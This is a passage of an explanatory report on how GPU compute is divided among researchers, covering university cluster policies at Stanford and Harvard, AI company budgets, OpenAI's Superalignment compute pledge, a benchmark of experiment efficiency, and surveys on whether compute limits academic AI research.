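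Short time limits help the queue move. Users who request less than the maximum time may also start sooner, because a short job can fit into a gap before a larger one begins. Stanford Research Computing therefore recommends accurate time requests, and warns that there is no upper bound on how long a job may wait.

Preemption lets people borrow idle GPUs on condition that they give them back. Slurm can cancel the borrower's job, put it back in the queue, or suspend it until the job that displaced it has finished, according to SchedMD's *Preemption*. Staff can set a minimum time that a job must run before it can be preempted, and a grace period (zero by default) between warning a job and stopping it. According to NC State's *Slurm Partitions and Resources*, borrowers there can run jobs for up to four days on idle nodes that belong to research groups, but a job that loses its node goes back to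 the queue and restarts from the beginning.

A training program can survive this if it saves checkpoints. A checkpoint is a file that holds the weights and the other numbers the program needs to carry on. Saving too rarely loses work, while saving too often wastes time. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReclaimNet*, adapt a standard formula for the best interval, which in its simplest form is:

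interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between interruptions)

If someone interrupts the job once a day and each save takes a minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 1,440), or about 54 minutes. The job then loses an average of 27 minutes of work to the interruption and spends another 27 minutes a day on saves, which together is less than 4% of the day.

Slow storage makes this much worse. Saving the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, which takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, takes 13 minutes over a one-gigabit network connection. The best interval between saves rises to more than three hours, and the lab loses about 14% of each day. Borrowed GPUs are therefore more useful to labs with fast storage or small models.

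### Harvard's clusters

The Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). A $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan funds the institute.

The Kempner Institute decides who can use the cluster and divides it by fair-share. In its guidelines for the 2024–25 academic year, the institute assigned 70% of the shares to its directors, its investigators and the associate faculty who had helped pay for the cluster (Kempner Institute, 2024). Associate faculty who hadn't paid got 6%, research fellows 11%, graduate students 12% and undergraduates 1%. Per laboratory, the first group got about three times as much as the associate faculty who hadn't paid.

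At Harvard's Kempner Institute, a professor had to contribute at least $300,000 to get a larger fair-share, which came with no priority in the queue. Someone who paid for 5% of a year's purchase got credit for 5% of its computing power. If the professor left Harvard, the hardware stayed and the institute gave no refund. Owners at Stanford are better off in a busy week, because the scheduler clears other users' jobs from their nodes on demand. Kempner doesn't cancel a running job to give a contributor a GPU.

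The Kempner Institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* add caps on top of fair-share. One user can hold 16 GPUs at once, one lab can hold 96, and each job must end within two days. A researcher with the 4,100-hour training run could split it into six jobs and finish in just under 11 days on 16 GPUs, plus any time in the queue. The institute also has a partition with no caps, but other jobs can preempt those running there. If someone monopolises the cluster, staff can cancel their jobs without notice or cut their fair-share.

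Larger projects need a reservation from a committee, whose decision is final. The committee can reduce the number of GPUs or move the dates, and under the 2024–25 guidelines it could pause reservations in the two weeks before a major conference deadline.

Harvard researchers outside the Kempner Institute can use its idle GPUs through a preemptible queue, according to the institute's *Access by FASRC Users*. The institute also announced that faculty whose work fits its mission can compete for an award of up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. The largest award is about 46,000 GPU-hours, enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model 11 times. Faculty whose work doesn't fit the mission can use only the idle GPUs.

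In October 2026, Harvard was considering a second cluster of about the same size for the whole university. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs Kempner, told The Harvard Crimson that it would cost roughly $25 million and be "a University resource for all", with central control over which GPUs to buy and how to use them. The sum wasn't final, but for 1,144 GPUs it would come to about $22,000 each. An H100 costs $30,000 in the *MLSYSIM* example, so Harvard might have to buy fewer or cheaper GPUs. Under NSF's 15% rule, running costs would be up to $3.75 million a year.

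Under central control, one institute would no longer decide who gets access, but someone would still have to ration the GPUs. Sabatini called demand for them at Harvard "essentially infinite". If the new cluster copied Kempner's cap of 16 GPUs per user, 72 people could fill it. Sabatini also hopes the cluster will support projects that use many GPUs for months. Each such project would leave fewer GPUs for everyone else, so the university will have to choose between a few big projects and many small ones.

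Separate clusters have some advantages. Harvard's medical school, for example, runs its own, with tighter security for patient data. But labs that buy their own GPUs add to the cost, and Harvard had already started a smaller effort, the Central GPU Cluster, partly to reduce such purchases, according to Harvard University RCD's *Services*.

### How much hardware sits idle

Despite this high demand, many privately owned GPUs on campuses sit idle for much of the day. Jia and colleagues monitored 54 nodes in four buildings of one university for two months and found average use below 35%. The owners had volunteered to share, so their machines may have been idle more often than most. But the figure suggests that a university could get much more computing from hardware it already has.

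Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GPUnion*, tried sharing 22 GPUs in 11 servers. A small program on each server reported to a central scheduler when its GPUs were free. The scheduler then sent jobs there in containers, which keep a guest's code away from the owner's files. Owners could end a guest's job at any moment with a kill switch. If a server stopped responding, the scheduler restarted the job on another server from its last checkpoint.

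Over six weeks, average GPU use rose from 34% to 67%. If every GPU gained equally, the increase matched the output of seven fully used GPUs. Students also ran 40% more interactive sessions, in which they test code directly instead of waiting for a queued job. The rise in use was large for a system that took about 5,000 lines of code, but Li and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of it could have come from a busier period in the labs.

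A separate test of interruptions used 20 training jobs on two nodes and simulated departures by the machines' owners. When owners gave notice, 94% of jobs moved to another machine in time. Jobs interrupted two to four times took only 3–7% longer to train. When owners left without notice, jobs lost all progress since their last checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues found that 42% of departures came without notice from the owner, mostly around lunch and in the early evening. GPUnion's 94% would therefore apply to little more than half of the departures on a campus like theirs. In response, they built ReclaimNet, which saves checkpoints more often at the hours when owners tend to come back. When moving jobs, it prioritizes machines that can receive the data in time and are likely to stay available. In their trial, jobs lost 66% less work than under Slurm's usual method of stopping and requeuing them.

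Some operators leave GPUs idle on purpose. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes DHinfra, an Austrian cluster for humanities researchers. Its operators give users prioritised access and accept lower peak use as a result. The report doesn't compare this policy with a stricter one, but it makes sense for people who want to open a notebook and start work. Early on, the operators also found that some users' code wasted its GPUs. Their team, equivalent to about 1.5 full-time staff, monitors usage and contacts those users. Aalto University in Finland also keeps some GPUs mostly idle so that people can test code at short notice, as Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* explains.

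### Why owners keep GPUs they leave idle

The main thing an owner buys is a short wait, and waits grow very quickly as a machine fills up. For a single machine with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is:

wait = average job length × use / (1 − use)

If jobs take ten hours on average, the wait for a single server is about five hours when it is busy 35% of the time, 20 hours at 67% and eight days at 95%. Waits are much shorter in a large shared pool at the same level of use, because a job can take whichever GPU becomes free first. But an owner who gives up a private server has to trust that the pool will be large enough and that other people won't fill it.

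A $30,000 GPU that lasts five years costs about 70 cents per hour of use if it is always busy and $2 if it is busy 35% of the time, before electricity and staff. But the owner has already spent the money and usually gets nothing back for lending the machine when it is idle. Li and colleagues suggest giving owners credits for the time they contribute, which they could perhaps spend on other people's GPUs later. Without such a reward, a professor who lends a GPU mostly takes on the risk of running strangers' code and of finding the machine busy.

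Preemption removes most of the second risk, so condo owners have less reason to refuse. It doesn't help labs that need administrator rights, unusual hardware or a public web service, none of which Stanford allows on owners' nodes. Those labs may keep a separate server even if the university offers to host one.

Sharing also helps least when everyone is busy at once. Laboratories in the same field submit to the same conferences, so many want GPUs in the same few weeks. An owner whose server is idle in July may need all of it just before a deadline, when other owners have little to lend.

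## How do AI companies divide compute among research teams?

AI companies have far more compute than any university, but their researchers still compete for it with colleagues, with the training of the company's next big model and with paying customers. Companies publish little about how they divide it. Most of what outsiders know comes from financial documents and from researchers who got less compute than they wanted and left.

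### Where a company's compute goes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A year earlier, that share was as high as 44%. The outlet estimates that at least 66% of the 2026 spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and up to 7% to free public access.

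Research on this scale costs Anthropic sales. The company told investors that customers want more compute than it has, and each dollar it spent on serving them brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Spending another dollar on serving customers might bring in less, but a team that asks for more GPUs is still asking Anthropic to give up income now for the chance of a better model later.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving its models in 2024. The figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over. The total leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

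AI companies spend only a small part of their research computing budgets on the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release. These are rough shares of spending. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending.

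Research teams therefore compete mostly for compute to run experiments, and OpenAI had a great deal of it. At about $2 per GPU-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion GPU-hours, roughly 50 times what Britain's Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

A company can also rent out compute that its own researchers could use. In May 2026, while SpaceX was training Grok 5 at a site called Colossus II, it agreed to let Anthropic use part of Colossus II and an older site for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted in Willison (2026). By the time Anthropic filed its own documents, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that from early 2027 either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's researchers could then lose those GPUs within a few months.

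### Who decides, and how often

Companies order most of their compute long before they use it. Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it told investors that extra compute at short notice usually costs more. So in any given month, one team can get much more compute only if other teams or customers get less, or if the company pays a premium.

OpenAI resets its compute budget every quarter, according to Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Between budgets, researchers can ask for extra GPU time, which OpenAI calls "flex" compute. In the refusals Kahn describes, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among the executives who made the decisions, and Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the teams.

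OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). The executives who judge these requests are also responsible for the company's products and revenue. ACCESS also gives out credits, but volunteer experts judge the largest requests, and lead researchers can appeal.

People close to OpenAI told the newspaper that in the months before February 2026, researchers who didn't work on language models often got no compute, or too little to test their ideas. Teams working on the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's newest model beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

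Even senior researchers can be refused compute. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to work on models that keep learning without forgetting what they already know. OpenAI repeatedly refused to give him more compute, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*, which retells a Financial Times report. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing approach to language models was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years.

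Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term work. He said that foundational research still gets most of OpenAI's compute and includes hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's compute goes to research. The complaints could also be true, because a company can spend most of its compute on research and still give very little to teams outside language models. Outsiders also can't tell which projects Chen counts as foundational.

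Google's researchers have similar complaints, although the company makes its own AI chips, called TPUs. In 2025 Andrew Dai, a researcher in Google's AI lab, found that the company's Gemini model couldn't tell who was winning a board game from a photo he had taken. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that Google wouldn't provide enough compute and left, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Other current and former employees said that compute went mostly to high-priority projects such as Gemini, and that researchers considered access to compute when choosing which leaders to work with.

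Most of these accounts come from people who were disappointed, and teams that receive more GPUs have little reason to talk to reporters. But Google doesn't dispute that it has to ration. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, called it "compute constrained in the near term" and said that building leading AI models takes priority. Google describes its allocation process as rigorous and ongoing but doesn't explain the rules.

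The non-profit lab Ai2 is more open about how it divides compute. In October 2026 it published *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, which explains how its new scheduler divides GPUs using time budgets, fair-share and time-slicing (jobs take turns on the same hardware).

### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented dispute over compute inside an AI company concerns safety research at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of compute to run it on a very large scale.

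In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Leike posted at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

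Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that. It received far less in the quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. The team still did some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

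Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the boardroom fight can't fully explain the shortage.

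Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. The company didn't respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work, with close testing of the models it was developing.

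The team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Old hardware makes that share worth even less. In one of the NAIRR proposals described earlier, an H100 did the work of two older GPUs. At that ratio, 2% of a company's GPU-hours could be only about 1% of its useful compute.

### What 20% could mean

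OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, one source told Kahn. The figure could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 10,000 GPUs by July 2023. The number is invented, but the ratios would be the same for any other.

| Reading | GPUs in the first year | GPU-hours over four years | GPU-hours due after ten months |
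|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 70 million | 14.6 million |
| 5% a year | 500 | 17.5 million | 3.7 million |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 100 | 17.5 million | 0.7 million |

"20% each year" gives the team four times as much compute as "5% a year". The first is a fifth of what the GPUs can do in all four years, while the second is a fifth of one year's output spread over the whole period. Timing matters even more. When OpenAI closed the team after about ten months, the team should have received 20 times as much compute under "20% each year" as under the reading that leaves most of the compute to the end. A team that had received 1–2% would have been far behind under either of the first two readings, but on schedule under the last, provided that OpenAI meant to deliver a huge amount in the fourth year.

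The promise also covers only compute "secured to date", which excludes everything OpenAI bought later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A fifth of that would be $10 billion. But if the compute secured by July 2023 was worth the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024, OpenAI could keep its promise on this reading by giving safety research 5% of that amount a year, which is $340 million, or 0.7% of the 2026 budget.

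### OpenAI's defence

In 2024 Senator Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

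The original announcement supports part of this defence. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it never clearly promised the whole 20% to Superalignment. But it did promise the compute for one problem, controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

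OpenAI can still say that it has until July 2027 to meet its pledge. Read literally, the pledge set no minimum for any year, so the early shortfall doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI announced a team and a large amount of compute together, then refused the team's requests without telling its members when the compute would come.

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is on course, because Kwon and Altman gave no figure for the compute safety research had received so far. The breakdown of Anthropic's spending in Tom's Hardware also has no separate line for safety research. A percentage alone wouldn't be enough, since a company could raise it by relabelling ordinary work as safety or by counting hours on old GPUs.

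Even 1% of a large company's compute is a lot by academic standards. At $2 per GPU-hour, 1% of OpenAI's 2024 spending would buy about 34 million GPU-hours, roughly 70% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Whether that is enough depends on the problem and on how well a team chooses its experiments.

### Better experiments on the same budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much the choice of experiments matters. Human experts and AI models worked on eight AI research problems, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. Participants only described the experiments they wanted. To minimize the effect of programming skill, the same separate AI model wrote the code, ran it and reported the results for everyone. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the human standard.

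Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published a similar one. In that problem, the participant picks 500 million tokens from a large collection of unfiltered web text in nine languages and uses them to train a small model. Each language counts equally towards the score. An equal split gives each language about 55 million tokens, but the collection has only 12 million in Zulu, so the model would train on the same Zulu text more than four times. The participant could test whether this repetition does harm, or use the GPU time to find a better way of removing spam, but every experiment uses up part of the 40 hours.

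The main measure is a ratio, taken at a score that both the expert and the model reached:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning that on average it needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between problems. OpenAI's older o1 model scored 0.07, so the expert could match its final result in under three hours. Both models had the same hardware and programmer, but Opus 5.5 used its GPU time about 30 times as efficiently.

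The experiment records suggest some reasons. Older models often found one solution that worked and then spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong recent model, rarely repeated a run to check the result, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to drop a bad idea early.

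A company can also use compute to have a model reason instead of running experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it often wrote down predictions and decided in advance when it would stop a failing run. It became an estimated 1.4 times as efficient, at 53% higher total cost, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. This reasoning also needs hardware, so AI systems that help with research add to the demand for a company's GPUs.

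The experiments in TasteVal ran one after another on a single GPU, so a multiplier of two means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, not that a team with good judgement needs only half the GPUs. Large companies, by contrast, run many experiments at once and often need to test ideas on big models. TasteVal's problems also come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The Superalignment team had no such score, because nobody could test its methods on a superintelligent system that didn't exist yet.

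Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the research problems themselves, so TasteVal doesn't measure how well anyone decides which problems deserve compute. A company has to make that decision, and it is what Tworek and Pachocki disagreed about.

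## How far does compute decide which AI research gets done?

Surveys differ on how much a shortage of compute limits AI researchers' work. In 2022, US researchers told Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that they lacked people and data more often than compute. In 2024, academics in a smaller survey said they could typically use about four GPUs at a time, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. The two surveys asked different questions, and the field changed a lot between them.

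### What researchers said they lacked

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Georgetown survey, which ran from late spring to July 2022. The researchers listed about 31,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or had AI jobs in industry. Fewer than 2% replied, 410 in full and 123 in part. Two-thirds of the full replies came from universities.

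Asked about their most significant project of the previous five years, 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

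Compute can rank behind talent and still affect most people's projects. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least "sometimes" revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, and 57% had rejected at least one for the same reason. They revised projects for lack of compute about as often as for lack of researchers.

The budget question may also understate the demand for compute. Of the academics, 82% used on-premises hardware, and 46% used nothing else. A professor who gets free GPU time from the university has good reason to spend extra money on a postdoc. When asked what the government could usefully provide, respondents gave compute 268 votes, behind grants with 325 but ahead of data with 238 and technical staff with 148.

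In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academics what hardware they had. Over three weeks in April 2024, 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several nodes. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs.

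Khandelwal and colleagues found these people by word of mouth and through Twitter and academic Slack channels, so researchers who were unhappy with their hardware may have been likelier to answer. Fifty replies are also too few to establish how common each complaint is. The figure of four GPUs has better support. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four GPUs, in a much larger study of conference papers. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks.)

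In the same study, papers on foundation models rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the Georgetown survey closed. Gelles and colleagues therefore surveyed people when few of them worked on the models that need the most compute.

Labs can now also replace some talent with compute. In *TasteVal*, an AI model wrote and ran the code for every experiment, work that many respondents in 2022 would have hired a programmer to do. A lab with enough credits for a commercial model can buy some of that labour, so compute might rank higher if someone repeated the survey today.

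### How far four GPUs can go

Skilled use of software can make up for some missing hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long academic machines would take to train well-known models, including Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s, the generation before the H100, would take 41 days with ordinary software settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings.

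Some of these settings have no downside for the user, such as compiling the model into code that suits the GPU. Others save memory but are expected to slow training down, such as discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, or dividing the model's numbers among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. In practice, these methods sometimes made training faster, because each GPU could use the freed memory to process more text at once. The best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a lab that picked at random could easily waste half its compute.

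A student who can find the right settings more than doubles what four GPUs can do, which supports the respondents in 2022 who put talent first. But the training times are optimistic, because Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated them from a few training steps on random data and left out queues, crashes and failed attempts. Even by these estimates, the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 170 days to train on four A100s.

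Labs can also spend more on hardware to finish training sooner. Four H100s in a $130,000 machine would train Pythia-1B in eight days, while two desktop GPUs in a $4,000 machine would take 108. The cheaper machine can do the training run, but one run rarely answers a research question. Comparing two training methods, with each run repeated once as a check, takes four runs. That would take 72 days on four A100s and well over a year on the desktop GPUs.

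Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic groups often skip such comparisons and that this harms the whole field. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that links images with text. Researchers first credited its success to its contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the loss deserved less of the credit, but many people had already built on the original explanation.

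### Projects that researchers never propose

Academics may report little frustration because they have already chosen projects that fit their hardware. Gelles and Kinoshita gave this explanation in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), an interview about their survey. One respondent had told them, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and saw "several lifetimes worth" of such projects. The survey counted only projects that people had rejected, revised or abandoned. A student who has never had more than four GPUs may never think of training a large model, and the survey would not count that.

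If this explanation is right, people who use little compute should worry less about getting it. In the survey, concern about future access did rise with use, and the academics who used the most compute were the most concerned. But some people may like problems that need little compute and would study them whatever hardware they had, and the survey can't distinguish them from the people this explanation fits.

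Published papers give the explanation more support. In Hao and colleagues' study, only 13% of papers focused on the initial training of foundation models, which took significantly more GPUs than other work. About 49% focused on inference, or how finished models perform in use, and 36% on adapting models after initial training. From 2022 through 2024, most projects used one to eight GPUs, even as the number of papers rose sharply. The most popular models were Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. A university lab can build on training it could never have paid for, but what it can study then depends partly on what companies choose to release.

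Khandelwal and colleagues' survey comes closest to asking which projects researchers don't pursue for lack of compute. Only 17% of respondents trained even small models (under 1 billion parameters) from scratch, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. But they might not follow through, and some of those experiments might not be worth the GPU time.

In a 2022 survey, academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that academics settled for smaller projects, which should have used less compute. But GPU-hours may hide a difference, because they count an hour on any GPU as the same. An A100 can do more than four times as many calculations in an hour as an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities, and the academics did report spending less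 money. The survey also had only 120 full replies from industry, across companies of all sizes, so it is weak evidence about the few that train the largest models.

Researchers may also do better work because they have less compute. In June 2026 the British government announced up to £60 million for two new AI labs, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Their aims include AI that runs on widely available hardware and learns without vast central data centres, according to the science ministry (DSIT) announcement *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Jakob Foerster, an Oxford professor, said in Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* that the UK can't win simply by trying to outspend the largest technology companies. A shortage of compute has openly set the direction of research here, possibly for the better. The labs will still get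 computing time worth tens of millions of pounds.

If researchers have chosen their work to suit the hardware they had, offering more compute to everyone could widen the gap between them. Gelles and colleagues point out that those who already use a lot of compute would be the most motivated to seek more. That would fit the pattern on the American national machines, where a small share of universities accounts for most of the use.

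### GPUs, acceptance and citations

Hao and colleagues also tested whether papers that used more compute were more successful. They collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used keywords to pick out 5,889 on foundation models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to search each paper for the number and type of GPUs.

Institutions with more computing power, measured in calculations per second, tended to produce papers with more citations. The number of GPUs an institution had was more weakly linked to citations. Some institutions with little compute also produced highly cited papers.

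Hao and colleagues write in their introduction that greater GPU access goes with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Only one of the eight, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects. They compared ICLR's accepted papers with 613 that reviewers had rejected or authors had withdrawn. On average, the unsuccessful papers used fewer GPUs and had smaller teams, but the two groups looked very similar overall. A few huge projects can also distort an average. Accepted papers across the eight conferences used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46.

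More compute could well help a paper get accepted. One respondent to the Georgetown survey complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the compute to run more. But Hao and colleagues' figures can't show that GPUs were the cause, because labs with many GPUs usually have other advantages, such as experienced staff and a famous name. Success also attracts grants that pay for more GPUs, so it may partly explain why these labs have so many. And a paper that releases a newly trained model may be cited by the model's users even if the paper's ideas are ordinary.

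The GPU data are also incomplete, since only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs were used. To see what was missing, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers. The authors gave a GPU count for 288 of the papers. Human readers found a count in only 172 of the same papers, and GPT-4o mini found one in 116.

Where a paper and its author both gave a GPU count, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% reported fewer. Some respondents said the extra GPUs could have been used for experiments that were left out of the final paper. Published figures therefore often understate what a project needed, and a newcomer who relies on them to plan a similar project may run out of compute.

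Limited compute hasn't kept universities out of this research. Academics were senior authors on 4,851 papers, compared with 1,425 for company researchers. But these counts leave out research that companies don't publish, which probably includes much of their most expensive work.

### The growing gap in hardware

A university lab that can do good research on four GPUs today may still fall behind if everyone else's hardware improves faster. The annual growth rates that Shu and colleagues estimated for 2020 to 2025 add up to large differences over five years:

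| Type of machine | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| University clusters | 18% | 2.3 times |
| National systems | 43% | 6 times |
| Industry | 78% | 18 times |

At these rates, industry's capacity relative to universities' grows about eightfold in five years. The rates are rough, though. Shu and colleagues don't show how they calculated them, and their own examples of national machines don't match the 43%. The fastest national machine went from 0.20 exaflops in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which is 72% a year. (An exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second.)

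The industry examples use a different measure of speed. NVIDIA's Eos can do 18.4 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work. On the 64-bit test used to rank the world's supercomputers, it reaches only 0.12 exaflops, about 150 times less. If the growth rates mix the two measures, they could be badly wrong.

Even accurate growth rates would describe whole machines, mostly the biggest ones. They don't show how much compute one researcher gets or how much is wasted, and many campus GPUs sit idle for much of the day. A university cluster that has more than doubled in five years also lets its users do more than before. The gap matters most for questions that researchers can answer only on very large models, such as whether a training method that works on a small model also works on a very large one.

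### What British users reported

To find out what researchers do with more compute, the British government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the first phase of AIRR, the national programme that includes Isambard-AI and Dawn. Salmon (2026) reports the findings in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said the benefits of access outweighed the time and resources needed to get it.

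These answers show that people valued the machines and could do useful work on them. They don't show how much of that work depended on AIRR, because everyone who answered had already got access. Suppose that 40 out of 100 users report an innovation, and that 30 of those would have managed it anyway on a university cluster or rented GPUs. AIRR would then deserve credit for ten, but the survey doesn't measure how many users would have managed without it. Users of a free service also have an interest in keeping it, and "innovation" can mean anything from a new medical test to a slightly faster program.

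London Economics also found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the study period. This seems to conflict with government statements. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a lack of computing power had "too often" held back researchers and start-ups (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The UK government's June 2026 guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, still refers to "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI.

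Both accounts could be true. Researchers used to small machines may not have applied, and AIRR limits how much each applicant can request. A machine can have room for every project its rules allow while other projects go without. The spare room may not last. The evaluation found early signs that capacity was limiting demand as more users arrived through routes such as Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that gives start-ups computing time.

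The consultancy Technopolis tried to measure demand for compute across the UK, including private clusters and commercial clouds. According to Salmon, it put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and predicted 1.1 trillion by 2031, about 30 times as much. In July 2025 the UK government had expected demand to grow only 5.7 times by 2035.

The new figures are hard to believe. A GPU that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so the lower estimate of current demand works out as:

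33 billion GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.8 million GPUs

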